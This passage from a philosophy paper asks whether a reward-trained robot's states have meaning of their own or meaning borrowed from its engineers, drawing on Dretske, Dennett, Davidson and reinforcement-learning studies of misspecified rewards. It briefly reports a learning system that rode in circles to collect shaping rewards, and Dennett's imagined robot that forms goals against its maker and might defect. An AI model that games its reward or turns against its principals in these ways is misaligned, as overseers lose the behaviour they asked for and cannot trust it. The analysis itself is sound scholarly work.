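Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026) rejects Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument altogether. For Cojocariu, organisms achieve grounding through encounters with a world that concerns them, and language neither creates nor implements this connection. The raters are organisms with concerns, but on this view their rankings would not give the model concerns of its own. Shea's rat example only partly answers this objection. It shows that a learned outcome can have a function without being good for the learner, but the rat has other needs and the model may have none.

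### Who decides what counts as success

The engineers decided that the mushroom robot would gain a point for a pass and lose one for a failure, and training could keep only the states that did well by that standard. Dretske thought that the meaning of a doorbell's ring was tainted because the bell might have meant something else if our purposes had been different. We can say the same of B, since engineers with other purposes might have written a different reward function and produced a robot that responded to different things. Perhaps B's learned function is therefore an assigned function, which the engineers gave it slowly through training.

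A remark by Butlin makes this worry more pressing. He points out that every actual form of learning comes from natural selection or the design of artefacts, so learning itself has a function. He takes this as a further reason to think learning can set standards of success. But the robot's learning process has its function because people designed it.

Animals don't choose their basic rewards either. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, describes what Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward, in which the taste of an apple is just another sensation until the animal's own brain treats it as rewarding. One explanation is that evolution produced mechanisms that turn certain sensations into pleasure. Another, which may also be true, is that people set themselves goals, such as getting married, and reward depends on how far they are from reaching them.

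If evolution made pellets taste good to the bird, the bird didn't choose its rewards any more than the robot did, yet it would be strange to conclude that the content of the bird's state is borrowed. One relevant difference is that the robot's rewards came from its engineers' mental states, while the bird's came from natural selection, which has no intentions.

To see whether this makes B's content derived, suppose a second team wants to reward something different but, because of a typing error, writes the same reward function as the first team. They then train an identical robot, which goes through the same steps on the same 1,000 items. If learning fixes content, B means the same in both robots, because the same events reinforced it. Under principle D, B could mean something different in each robot, because the two teams wanted different things.

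So the content that learning gives B isn't derived. It stays the same when we change the engineers' intentions and leave the training alone. The engineers' choice of reward is a cause of B's content, but it isn't part of what constitutes that content. In the same way, a couple who move to France may cause their child to learn French without deciding what the words mean.

Shea's account supports this answer. Suppose someone in an experiment learns to press a key because it earns points that she can exchange for money. The points she has earned explain her habit, and why money reinforces her behaviour is "a further question". The corresponding question about the robot is why certain outcomes reinforce its behaviour, and the engineers' choice of reward explains that. Shea also accepts design as a source of functions, but he sets it aside when he explains underived content, because functions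 from design depend on the designer's mental states.

Shea also describes a case without a designer. An earthquake in an engineer's workshop throws together a machine that always moves to a certain point on the bench. At first the machine can't succeed or fail at anything. But if it has recharged a few times from a power source at that point, reaching it counts as success and stopping elsewhere counts as failure. Shea says that accidental systems that learn from feedback would likewise acquire functions after a short time. If such machines can have functions, then functions don't require engineers' intentions.

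### What B would mean

This defence makes B's content independent of what the engineers wanted, but B may not mean what they would like it to mean. Under Whyte's principle S, what a basic desire is for depends on what ends it and reinforces the behaviour. Suppose the mushroom robot has a state that keeps it searching until an item passes the scanner and then switches off for a while. A pass ends this state and reinforces picking, whether or not the item is edible. If the scanner rejected an edible mushroom, the state would continue and picking would become less likely. By S, the robot desires items that pass, and by R, B means "will pass the scanner".

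We get the same result without this extra state if the robot has a goal in Butlin's sense. The goal would be greater reward, and picking an item contributes to it exactly when the item will pass. On either account, the robot made no mistake when it picked the lookalikes in the wood, and its only mistakes were the ten on the training set.

Someone who wants B to mean "edible" could appeal to the robot's history. Every item that passed in training was edible, so whenever training rewarded the robot for picking an item that passed, it also rewarded it for picking an edible one. Shea discusses a rat that learns to find a submerged platform in a tank of water. He thinks the rat's learned function is to reach the platform, and that the unpleasantness of not reaching it is the feedback that explains why the rat learned. By analogy, we could treat picking edible items as the robot's function and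 the scanner's results as feedback.

The analogy is unconvincing because the scanner later passed the lookalikes, which suggests that it had been responding all along to something they share with edible mushrooms, not to edibility itself. The robot earned its points in training because items had that shared property. Shea says that when a macaque picks up a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help explain why it learned to reach, but only getting the grape does so directly. For the robot, an item's passing the scanner explains the reward more directly than its being edible does, because the robot earned one point for any item that passed, whether or not it was edible.

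With an animal, we could look back past learning to natural selection. Sweetness may reinforce a bird's habit of eating a certain fruit, but we might still say the bird's state is about food, because selection made sweetness rewarding when sweet things nourished the bird's ancestors. The corresponding fact about the robot is that its engineers chose the scanner because they wanted edible mushrooms. If we use this fact to give B the content "edible", we rely on the engineers' purposes again, and B's content is derived. If we leave their purposes out, B's content can be the robot's own, but it seems to be "will pass the scanner".

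Selection among robots might offer a way around this. Suppose several companies sell mushroom robots with different scanners, and only the robots that reliably bring back edible mushrooms stay on the market. B would then have a history in which edibility mattered, even if no engineer had ever thought about it. But the robots would stay on the market because customers wanted edible mushrooms, so we would have replaced the engineers' desires with the customers'.

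### When learning ends

Fodor objected that Dretske has to draw an arbitrary line between learning and what comes after it. A state can misrepresent something only once it has a function, and on Dretske's account it gets that function by learning. Suppose B occurs halfway through training, and the robot picks an inedible item and loses a point. On this account, B isn't yet a false belief because it is still acquiring its content, but it would be one if the same thing happened the day after training ended.

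What a state means can also depend on when we say learning ended. Suppose the bird ate only pellets for a month, then both pellets and red berries for a week. If learning ended after the month, the bird's visual state meant "pellet" and was wrong about every berry. If learning included the last week, the state may have meant "pellet or berry", in which case the bird made no mistakes.

Machines may seem to have a clear point at which learning ends, because engineers often stop training once performance is good enough and then leave the network unchanged. Butlin holds that a system becomes an agent gradually as learning explains more of its outputs, and that it remains one after engineers freeze it because its outputs still result from learning. But this is a claim about agency, and it doesn't tell us when B could first be wrong. If B gets its content when the network is frozen, the engineers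 have some control over that content after all, because they decide when to stop training.

Shea's account suggests a better response. He says that stabilisation comes in degrees, so a function might build up gradually, with no exact moment at which B starts to misrepresent things. Early in training it would be indeterminate whether a bad pick was a mistake. That seems tolerable, since it is just as hard to say when a child learning to count first gets a sum wrong and when she is only making noises. But it means the learning view can't give every occurrence of B a definite content.

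Fodor also complained that Dretske's account gives no content to states an animal is born with. Dretske accepted this and denied that there are innate beliefs. On his view, no belief guides a newly hatched cuckoo when it rolls the other eggs out of the nest, because it has had no chance to learn.

A similar problem arises when engineers copy a trained network. A manufacturer might train one mushroom robot and install its network in 9,999 others. Butlin's definition may allow the copies to count, because their outputs also result from a process that includes learning, though the learning took place in another machine. But Dretske's second condition requires the system itself to learn. If each robot is a separate system, B has content of its own in the trained robot and only an assigned function in the others, although all 10,000 would pick the same mushrooms.

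## The interpretivist view that rejects the contrast between original and derived content

An interpretivist would see no reason to treat the trained robot differently from its 9,999 copies, because interpretivists ascribe beliefs and desires to make sense of behaviour, and all 10,000 robots behave alike. Dennett, the best-known interpretivist, also thinks that human thoughts have no deeper kind of content than the states of a well-made robot.

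If he is right, nobody can object to the designer-desire thesis on the grounds that B's content would be derived. The thesis could still be false, because an interpretivist can look for the best reading of B without treating the engineers' desires as decisive.

### The robot that has to last until 2401

Dennett's argument starts from a sleeper whose robot guards her capsule until 2401. She could have put the capsule in a fixed installation, but then it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So she builds a robot that can move, like an animal. Other sleepers may have sent out robots that compete with hers for energy, so it has to be able to bargain and form alliances. She will be unconscious, so she can't approve its plans. It will form goals of its own, some of them against her purposes, and another robot might persuade it to abandon her for a different cause.

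We can set out the argument like this:

1. An artefact has only derived content, however sophisticated it is.
2. The sleeper's robot is an artefact, so its plans have only derived content, even when they go against her purposes.
3. Natural selection built human beings as survival machines for their genes, much as the sleeper built the robot as a survival machine for herself.
4. If the robot's content is derived because she built it for her own ends, ours is derived because selection built us for the genes' ends.
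5. So human thoughts have only derived content.

Dennett's opponents hold premise 1, and he wants to show them that it leads to an unwelcome conclusion. He can accept the conclusion himself, because he thinks that derived content is real and is all that believers need.

Dretske rejects premise 1 because he thinks the robot's states could acquire original content through learning. Dennett replies that natural selection also works by trial and error. If learning can give a state its content during one animal's life, selection should be able to do the same for innate states over the history of a species.

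Searle and Fodor accept premise 1, so they have to resist the comparison in premise 4. Searle can grant that selection produced us and still say that our thoughts have intrinsic content because of what conscious brains are like. Fodor tried to explain error without appealing to selection. Suppose I mistake a cow for a horse and say "horse". According to Fodor, cows can make me say this only because the word is connected with horses, but horses would make me say it even if cows never did. So the word means "horse", and I have made a mistake.

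Dennett answers that we still can't tell whether the word means "horse" or "horse or anything that looks like one". For example, inedible lookalikes trigger the mushroom robot's B only because edible mushrooms do, which suggests that B means "edible". But edible mushrooms trigger B only because they have a certain look, so by the same reasoning, we could conclude that B is about the look.

The philosopher Saul Kripke held that whether a machine malfunctions depends on what its designer intended. In a passage written partly on Wittgenstein's behalf, he finds it bizarre to suppose that I lack direct knowledge of what I mean by "plus". Anyone who agrees will reject premise 4, because on this view no fact about my genes could show that I am wrong about what I mean. Dennett thinks this confidence is misplaced because, if we are artefacts, we have no special authority over what our thoughts mean.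 When two readings fit equally well, he thinks no further fact makes one of them right.

### What genes and selection could lend

Dennett raises an objection to his own view: "How could the literal depend on the metaphorical?" The sleeper has real intentions from which her robot's might derive, but genes don't want anything, and a biologist who calls a gene selfish is speaking much as Searle's gardener does when he calls his lawn thirsty.

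Dennett answers that selection does the designing and genes only benefit from it. Selection can favour a feature for one reason rather than another without representing any reason. Hearts pump blood and also make a rhythmic sound, but selection favoured them for the pumping. So there is a reason we have hearts, although nobody ever had it in mind. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), he adds that engineers differ from selection only in degree. Some engineers see the reasons for and against a design, while others adopt whatever solution happens to occur to them.

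This shows that engineers may be no better than selection at finding good designs. But the designer-desire thesis depends on what engineers want, and even an engineer who isn't clever wants her machine to do something.

A thought experiment in Dennett (1990), *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, gives his view more support. He imagines a world in which genetic engineers have long been secretly helping natural selection along. They might have left a signature, as the Houston company NovaGene did by spelling out something close to its name in the spare DNA of its products. If they hid their work, however, biologists might find no sure sign of it. It would be strange if the thoughts of otherwise identical animals had derived content in that world and original content in ours. But a perfect forgery differs from a genuine banknote only in its origin, and that difference matters,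 so someone who defines derived content by its origin can accept the strange result.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa complain that it is unclear what Dennett is trying to prove. In *Defending Non-Derived Content*, they find four conclusions in a version of his argument:

- Humans lack original content.
- Humans have only derived content.
- There is no distinction between original and derived content.
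- There is no such thing as original content.

They argue that Dennett establishes none of these for thoughts. His conclusions are also hard to reconcile, because if there is no distinction between original and derived content, it makes little sense to say that humans have only the derived kind. We could read Dennett more charitably as taking up his opponents' distinction, showing that it fails to separate people from robots, and then dropping it. That would give us a reason to stop using the distinction, but it wouldn't show that our thoughts have derived content.

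Adams and Aizawa also point out that even if people are born with some knowledge, their genes don't use it. A map has derived content because people read it to find their way. Nothing reads our thoughts on behalf of our genes, so the content selection gives us isn't derived by the usual definition.

The definition also creates a regress. If every state with content had to derive it from another thinker's states, there would have to be an endless line of thinkers. Adams and Aizawa consider the suggestion that language came first, perhaps as something like the alarm calls vervet monkeys use to distinguish predators above from predators below, and that thoughts later got their content from it. They reply that this language would still have content it hadn't derived from anything. Dennett stops the regress at natural selection, which has no thoughts to derive content from. He remarks that if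 anything deserves to be called original, it is the intentionality of selection. Philosophers who base original content on biological functions could agree with much of this and still call our content original.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, challenges the comparison between selection and a programmer. Dennett needs selection to explain why people have thoughts with content, but Elliott Sober denies that selection explains why any organism has the traits it has. Suppose an animal has a useful trait that her brother lacks, and her brother dies young. Her daughter has the trait because she inherited it, not because her uncle died. Karen Neander replies that selection can help explain traits when its effects accumulate over generations.

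Nanay then argues that winning this dispute would not be enough for Dennett. Nanay's shirt was white partly because he had avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say its colour was derived from his carefulness. When people call a computer's content derived, they mean the programmer's design is sufficient to explain what the computer is supposed to do.

Nanay doubts that selection can be sufficient in the same way. Selection favoured my ancestors' hearts, so it can give my heart a function only if mine is the same type of thing as theirs. If we say they are the same type because they have the same function, we are arguing in a circle. We can't rely on shape, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent doesn't work either, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share an origin but are different types of limb. Nanay thinks we would have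 to mention their functions again to separate them.

The charge of circularity may be hasty. Selection favoured my ancestors' hearts for pumping blood, and we can state this fact about the past without assuming that my heart has a function. But the shirt example doesn't depend on that charge. Showing that selection helped produce our thoughts isn't enough to show that they derive their content from it.

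Nanay stresses that his argument doesn't show that computers can't think. He also grants that a programmer's design is enough to explain a computer's content. This is plausible for a program someone wrote line by line, but less so for B, which nobody designed. He mentions that it is more promising to deny that a machine's content is derived when the machine acquires abilities without relying on built-in routines. Denying this would be a reason to reject premise 1.

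### Reading thoughts from behaviour alone

We can accept much of Dennett's interpretivism without holding that content derives from anyone. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) accepts that what an animal believes depends on how it relates to its surroundings, but denies that we need to know what selection or an owner designed it to do in order to tell what it believes. People ascribed thoughts to one another for centuries before anyone had heard of evolution.

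Dennett brings in design because we need some way to tell when a belief is false. Bennett considers an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes catches a piece of bark that the wind has blown past. We could say that it always thinks it is catching a fly and is sometimes wrong, or that it always thinks, correctly, that it is catching something small and dark. Dennett would decide between these descriptions by asking what selection favoured the behaviour for, and Bennett by looking at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in several other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, we have evidence that it wants flies and that it snapped at the bark by mistake.

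Bennett also limits when we should ascribe beliefs, through what he calls the unity condition. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. We can describe everything it does as one response to one stimulus, so we don't need to mention what it thinks. We do need to mention thoughts when an animal gets food by running, climbing or digging, depending on the circumstances, and the only thing that unites these episodes is that each tends to bring it food.

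Dennett replies that one theorist may see a unifying concept where another sees shorthand for a long list of reflexes. This makes it harder to draw a line between creatures that have beliefs and those that don't. But Bennett already treats having beliefs as a matter of degree, and we can still use his method to look for signs of belief.

Evolution has a more limited role in Bennett's account. If we have seen an animal get food by climbing and swimming, we need a reason to think the pattern is more than a coincidence before we expect the animal to dig for food tomorrow. Natural selection can provide one, and so can the animal's ability to learn from what has brought it food before. A trained robot could meet this requirement without an evolutionary history.

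### How much authority a designer has

Interpretivists can reach two verdicts on the designer-desire thesis. They may hold that the engineers' intentions are part of what makes an interpretation correct, so that B could mean something different if the engineers had wanted something different. Or they may treat those intentions only as evidence of what B means, in which case the engineers' desires don't fix its meaning.

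Dennett has said things that support each verdict. He thinks that some of a vending machine's responses count as errors only because of the purposes of the people around it, which suggests that purposes help make an interpretation of a simple device correct. But in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* he warns against taking any one person's purpose as final. An inventor, he writes, is "just another user", who usually knows more about the device than others do but can be wrong about what it is for. For example, someone who sets out to make a new kind of alarm clock may end up making a paperweight.

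Dennett compares interpreting machines with interpreting texts. Many literary critics deny that an author has the final say on what a poem means, and he extends this to artefacts. The Antikythera mechanism, a set of ancient Greek bronze gears found in a shipwreck in 1900, came with no explanation from its makers. Scholars concluded that it was a model of the planets because the periods of its wheels would have made it a good one. Even when a maker has left an explanation, it may not be enough. If the faded label on a bottle could be either "for feeling faint" or "for peeling paint", we should find out what the liquid does before deciding how to use it.

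Some of Dennett's critics use research in psychology and archaeology to argue that people can't interpret artefacts well without considering what their makers intended. Dennett can accept that makers' intentions are useful. If a robot does something ambiguous, he suggests first considering what it ought to have meant, given its situation, and asking its designers if that fails. But the designers may have lost their blueprints, or the robot may have changed in response to its surroundings in ways they can no longer follow. Dennett calls their opinions "valuable evidence" that may not settle the question.

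The designers' intentions need interpretation too. Dennett once umpired a baseball game and, on a close call, raised his thumb to signal "out" while shouting "safe". When the players asked which he had meant, he didn't know. He decided to go by the word because he was more practised at speaking than at signalling, but anyone else could have reasoned the same way. Even if a brain scan had revealed written instructions, someone would have had to interpret those as well.

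The mushroom engineers could be in a similar position. Suppose some species are safe when cooked but poisonous when raw, and nobody on the team ever thought about them. The engineers may have had no definite desire about whether the robot should pick these species. For an interpretivist, then, the designer-desire thesis explains the content of B by appealing to desires whose content also depends on interpretation. This need not be viciously circular, because we can interpret the engineers without mentioning the robot. But their desires can't be more definite than the best interpretation of them.

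### Davidson on belief, desire and causes

The philosopher Donald Davidson developed his account of interpretation by thinking about language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he wanted an empirical theory that could make sense of the speakers we meet. An interpreter needs to know what a speaker believes to tell what his words mean, but she also needs to know what his words mean to work out what he believes. The speaker's desires are also unknown, and they matter because what he does depends on what he wants as well as on what he believes.

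Whyte faced a similar circle and tried to escape it by fixing some desires first. Davidson's interpreter instead works everything out together, assuming from the start that the speaker is mostly rational and mostly right about his surroundings, an assumption called the principle of charity. If the man at the cupboard takes a biscuit and eats it with every sign of pleasure, we could still say that he wanted matches, but only by giving him some very peculiar beliefs about them, which would go against the principle of charity.

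On this view, an interpreter has to find beliefs and desires that together make sense of one agent. She can't simply combine the engineers' desire with the robot's belief, as the designer-desire thesis proposes. If she needs to ascribe a desire to the robot, the robot's own behaviour has to support it.

Davidson also required thinkers to have the right causal history. He imagined Swampman, a double of a person without that person's past, and held that it would have no thoughts at first because it had never encountered the things its words seemed to be about. He objected to Turing's test for a similar reason. In his view, a machine that answers questions as well as a person means nothing by its answers unless it has dealt with other speakers and with objects in a world it shares with them.

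Kuczynski, in *Davidson on Turing*, calls this reasoning fallacious, although he grants that a causal link with an object is part of some concepts. Davidson's requirement is less of a problem for the mushroom robot than for a program that only exchanges text, since training put 1,000 real items in front of the robot's camera. But the robot has dealt only with a scanner, not with other speakers. The engineers would have had a clearer role in Davidson's account if one of them had walked through the wood with the robot, pointing to the mushrooms and correcting its choices. She would then matter because she responded to the same objects as the robot, regardless of what she wanted from it.

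### The mushroom robot with and without the engineers' notes

An interpreter who comes across the mushroom robot in the wood, without knowing who made it, first has to decide whether to ascribe beliefs to it. If everything it picks has the same look and it always makes the same movement with its arm, she can describe its behaviour as a response to that look, and B would not be a belief by Bennett's unity condition. If it climbs banks, moves branches and digs through leaves to reach mushrooms that look very different from one another, she has more reason to think that it wants something.

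Next she has to decide what the robot wants. If it emptied its basket every evening, examined each item with a chemical sensor and threw out the inedible lookalikes, she could say that it wants edible mushrooms and picked the lookalikes by mistake. If it instead kept the lookalikes and went out of its way to collect plastic mushrooms that pass the scanner, that would suggest that it wants items that pass. But the robot that the engineers built does neither. Without further evidence, Bennett would let her leave the question open, and Dennett would add that there may be nothing more to find out.

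She can't settle the matter by charity, that is, by choosing whichever reading makes the most beliefs true. B was true more often if it means "will pass the scanner" than if it means "edible", but it was true every time if it is only about the look that triggers it, and that reading rules out error. As Dennett points out, we can always make a state more accurate by adding alternatives to its content, but the content then becomes less useful.

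He gives the example of fish, which, like many animals, have a mechanism that responds to patterns with vertical symmetry. In nature such a pattern usually means that another animal is facing you. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg therefore suggested that the mechanism signals something like "someone is looking at you", although other symmetrical patterns would also set it off. The false alarms are worth tolerating, because a fish that fails to notice a predator may be eaten. This reading makes the mechanism less accurate but explains why a fish would need it. The mushroom robot has nothing comparable to lose by picking a lookalike, so its needs don't give the same reason to choose the reading "edible".

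Now suppose that the interpreter finds the engineers' notes. The notes show that the engineers wanted edible mushrooms and used the scanner only to save time.

If the notes are only evidence, they help her decide what to investigate. She might test the robot with inedible mushrooms, or find out whether it has a way of correcting its mistakes. She can also ignore the notes if the robot's behaviour doesn't fit them. For instance, she wouldn't conclude that B means "gold" because an engineer had mistaken the scanner for a gold detector. This is an advantage over principle D, which seems to require that reading. But if "edible" and "will pass" still explain equally well everything the robot does and would do, the notes can't break the tie. They would be evidence only about the engineers, because there would be no further fact about B to discover.

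If the engineers' intentions are part of what makes an interpretation correct, the notes can break the tie. The interpreter is then trying to make sense of the robot and its users together, and the users treat a lookalike in the basket as a mistake. "Edible" is the reading of B that best fits this larger activity. This is the closest an interpretivist comes to accepting the designer-desire thesis, but it gives the engineers less authority than the thesis does. The cook who uses the robot and the museum that later buys it also belong to the activity, so the interpreter has to consider their purposes too.

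### Language models and borrowed meaning

It is harder to say who would give a language model its content. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss the view that these models are cultural technologies like photocopiers, which pass on information but don't create new content. One objection is that models produce sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald respond by showing how even new text can inherit its meaning from text that people wrote. On this account, the content comes from millions of writers, most of whom never wanted anything from the model.

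*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names are connected to the chains of communication by which people pass names to one another. It still holds that the model's outputs can be meaningful and true or false, and its subtitle, *Design Intention and Derivative Reference in Large Language Models*, suggests that the designers are a source of that meaning. This view is closer to the designer-desire thesis, although it concerns the words a model produces and not the internal states that cause them.

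Lederman and Mahowald also raise what they call the novel reference problem for the comparison with photocopiers. We can illustrate it with a hiker who describes an unfamiliar fungus to a chatbot and asks for a name. The chatbot suggests "marrowcap" and uses the word for that fungus throughout the rest of the conversation. No earlier writer used the word for it, and the engineers have never heard of it. An interpretivist could say that the word refers to the fungus because we can best explain the chatbot's replies by supposing that it means to talk about the fungus. The word's reference would then not have to derive from what anyone else means by it.

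Whether this explanation is good depends on whether we can make sense of the model as having wants and beliefs. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether models converse for reasons. People, for example, ask questions because they want to know something and believe the hearer may be able to tell them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* likewise treats whether a model has dispositions to act as a separate question from whether it has internal representations.

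We could apply Bennett's unity condition to the hospital chatbot. Suppose it asks a patient her weight before recommending a dose. If it asks only when the dose depends on weight and the patient hasn't already mentioned hers, and it uses the answers correctly, it makes sense to say that it wants to recommend the right dose and believes that weight matters. If it also asks people who only want to know the visiting hours, a habit learned from medical forms would better explain why it asks. We might use the company's instructions to choose which questions to test, but they wouldn't show that the chatbot wanted to recommend the right dose.

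The April 2026 preprint *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* places itself in Dennett's tradition and rejects the contrast between original and derived content for both brains and machines. It sets aside where a system's abilities came from, so a trained robot and its copies would have the same status. It also holds that a capable questioner detects a system's intentionality from its outputs, but that the questioner's judgment doesn't create it. The paper offers this as an alternative to Searle's view and doesn't claim to refute him on his own terms.

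According to the paper, disputes about meaning disappear once someone has specified the domain in which a system's outputs count as correct. But someone still has to choose whether the mushroom robot's domain is edible mushrooms or items that pass the scanner, and the engineers are only one group who might make that choice.

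## When the reward differs from what the engineers wanted

The reward function that engineers write differs from what they wanted in many cases, including that of the mushroom robot's scanner, so a defender of the designer-desire thesis has to choose between the two. Reinforcement learning researchers often speak of encoding a goal in a reward function. If engineers literally did this, the two would always agree and the defender would not have to choose.

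Some goals can't be expressed as a reward function. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that anyone who writes a goal as a reward function forces it to meet five conditions that Bowling and colleagues identified. One of these, completeness, requires that every pair of outcomes can be compared. An engineer may have no idea how to weigh a walk on the beach against breakfast, or happiness against justice, but a reward function puts them all on one scale and so ranks outcomes that she doesn't. Even when her goal meets the conditions, she may write a reward that differs from it.

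### Terrain that nobody planned for

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot, Rob. She wants Rob to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function for those. Rob then meets lava, for which the reward function has no sensible value, so Rob may drive straight into it.

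Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward that Alice wrote a proxy, and distinguish it from the true reward, which would capture what she wants. They propose that Rob should treat the proxy as an observation about the true reward, not as its definition. They compare this to how people interpret speech. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that the others aren't, because otherwise the speaker would have said that they all were. Rob should likewise consider what Alice probably meant, given the surroundings she had in mind when she wrote the reward.

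For this, Rob needs a model of how designers choose rewards:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w\*·φ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃)])

Here w\* is a list of weights that expresses what Alice really wants, w̃ is the list she writes down, and M̃ is the training environment. ξ is a path Rob might take, and φ(ξ) lists its features, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. π gives the probability of each path when Rob pursues the written reward in training. The expectation E is therefore the average value, by Alice's real standards, of the paths Rob takes in training. The higher this average is, the more likely she is to write that reward. β measures how good she is at choosing a reward. If β were zero, she would be equally likely to write any reward.

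Suppose Rob reaching the target is worth 10 to Alice, minus 1 for each square of grass he crosses, and she would hate him to touch lava. One reward function leads Rob along a path that crosses two squares of grass, which is worth 8 to her. Another leaves out grass, so Rob takes a short cut across five squares of it, which is worth 5. If β is 1, Alice is e³, or about 20, times as likely to write the first as the second. A third reward function is like the first but also subtracts 100 points for touching lava. Because there is no lava in training, it leads to the same path as the first, and Alice is equally likely to write either.

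Rob can use the formula in reverse to infer what Alice wants from the reward she wrote. If Alice leaves lava out of her reward, Rob learns nothing about her attitude to lava, since she would have been just as likely to write that reward if she loved it. In the experiments, Rob considered a range of aims that Alice might have had and planned for the worst of them. It avoided lava that a robot following the written reward literally would enter, although it did less well when a classifier first sorted every square into a familiar type of terrain. The same caution would make Rob avoid a pot of gold that Alice had forgotten to mention.

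Suppose that Rob follows the proxy literally and has a state, G, that makes it drive onto the next square. G occurs at the edge of the lava. By principle D, G means something like "the next square is safe to cross", because driving on gives Alice what she wants only if the square is safe. The next square is lava, so G is false. If the written reward fixes the content instead, G means that the next square will score well, which may be true.

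Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two versions of the case. In the first, Rob has no detector for lava and may mistake it for dirt. Something in Rob is wrong on either account, because Alice built the classifier to tell one kind of terrain from another. In the second, Rob has an accurate lava detector, but Alice's reward gives it no useful weight, so Rob detects the lava correctly and still drives into it.

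If a person did this, we wouldn't conclude that she had a false belief. She might know that there was lava ahead and walk on because she didn't mind dying. Principle R lets us say that her beliefs are true and her desires are unusual. Principle D doesn't, because the only desire it uses is Alice's. Whenever Rob does something that Alice doesn't want, D implies that one of Rob's states is false, even if Alice caused the problem by leaving something out. We don't treat people this way when they follow bad instructions. If a passenger wants to go to the airport but gives the address of a hotel, a taxi driver who takes her to the hotel hasn't made a mistake about the route.

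Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that some list of weights, w\*, expresses what Alice wants. But she may have no definite view about whether Rob should leave its route to collect a pot of gold, just as the mushroom engineers had no view about species that are poisonous only when raw.

### Rewards that differ from the aim on purpose

Alice wrote the wrong reward by accident. Engineers may also have good reasons to write a reward that doesn't match their aim. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate the designer's objective, which she uses to judge the agent's behaviour, from the reward she gives the agent to pursue. They argue that the two should often differ because real agents have limited memory and can't plan far ahead.

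In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in three corridors. There is always a worm at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it and can't remember where it has already looked. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the obvious reward is one point per worm.

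Sorg and colleagues compared this with rewards that also gave the bird points for novelty. The bird earned no novelty points for an action it had taken in the same place one step earlier, and more points the longer ago it had last taken that action there. They used a computer search to find the best balance between the two kinds of reward.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms per 10,000 steps |
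|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's objective | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 745 |

A bird that moved at random ate about 60 worms in the same time, so the designer's objective was far worse than no guidance. A bird that could keep track of where it had looked ate about 1,153. In another version, the bird could see the worm from anywhere and never needed to plan more than eight moves ahead. A bird able to plan that far did as well with the designer's objective as with any other reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that unlimited agents in general don't need a reward separate from the designer's objective.

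Suppose the bird has a state, N, that makes it enter a corridor it hasn't visited recently. Entering gets the designer a worm only if there is one at the end, so by D, N seems to mean that there is a worm there. If the bird always skips the corridor where it has just eaten, it finds the next worm on the first try half the time and on the second try otherwise. It makes three visits for every two worms, so N is false a third of the time. Most of the written reward is for novelty, so if that reward fixes the content, N means roughly that the bird hasn't been in that corridor lately, which is true every time.

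But it seems wrong to treat every visit to an empty corridor as a mistake. A woman who has lost her keys may look in her coat pocket without believing they are there. The designer wants a bird that searches well, and any bird that can't see the worms will sometimes search in the wrong place. A defender of D could reply that we should ask what makes the whole search successful, rather than a single visit. N might then mean that the corridor is worth checking. In this environment, a corridor is worth checking roughly when the bird hasn't checked it lately, so the designer's aim and the written reward give N almost the same content after all.

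The reward isn't always so close to what the engineers wanted. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) describe an agent that lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. They judge the agent by its fitness, a score that rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to this score, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues had a computer try 3,240 reward functions to see which led to the highest fitness.

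The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, but −0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty. In effect, it deducted 0.04 for thirst, although thirst does not itself reduce fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone included some penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, since some reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent neglected to eat. Nobody had wanted a 0.04 penalty for thirst. The experimenters were interested in fitness, and an automatic search found the figure.

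Suppose the agent has a state, W, that makes it drink when it reaches the water. In the original environment, we can say that W means "there is water here" whether we start from the fitness score or from the reward. Now suppose we move the agent to a world where thirst doesn't prevent eating, so going for a drink wastes time. If content depends on what serves the experimenters' aim, W has to mean that there is water here and that drinking it will help the agent eat. W is then false, even though the agent has found the water. If the written reward fixes W's content, W still means that there is water here, and it is true.

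The second description seems better, because someone who eats too much sugar needn't be wrong about where the sugar is. A defender of D might say that the experimenters also wanted the agent to drink, as a means of getting it to eat. But the experimenters would give up that desire once they realised drinking had become pointless. According to D, W would then lose its meaning, even though the agent carried on drinking as before.

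When engineers deliberately choose a reward that differs from their aim, the written reward seems to be a better guide than the aim to the content of the machine's beliefs. This doesn't much help the view that the engineers' desires fix that content, because we would be using the reward to say what the machine was after, and the engineers' reason for choosing it would play no part.

### Payments that nobody wants

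Engineers sometimes add rewards to a reward function only to make learning faster. A robot that earns points only when it docks may wander for a long time before it docks by chance. Extra points along the way can help, but they can also teach the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a learning system for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The system learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

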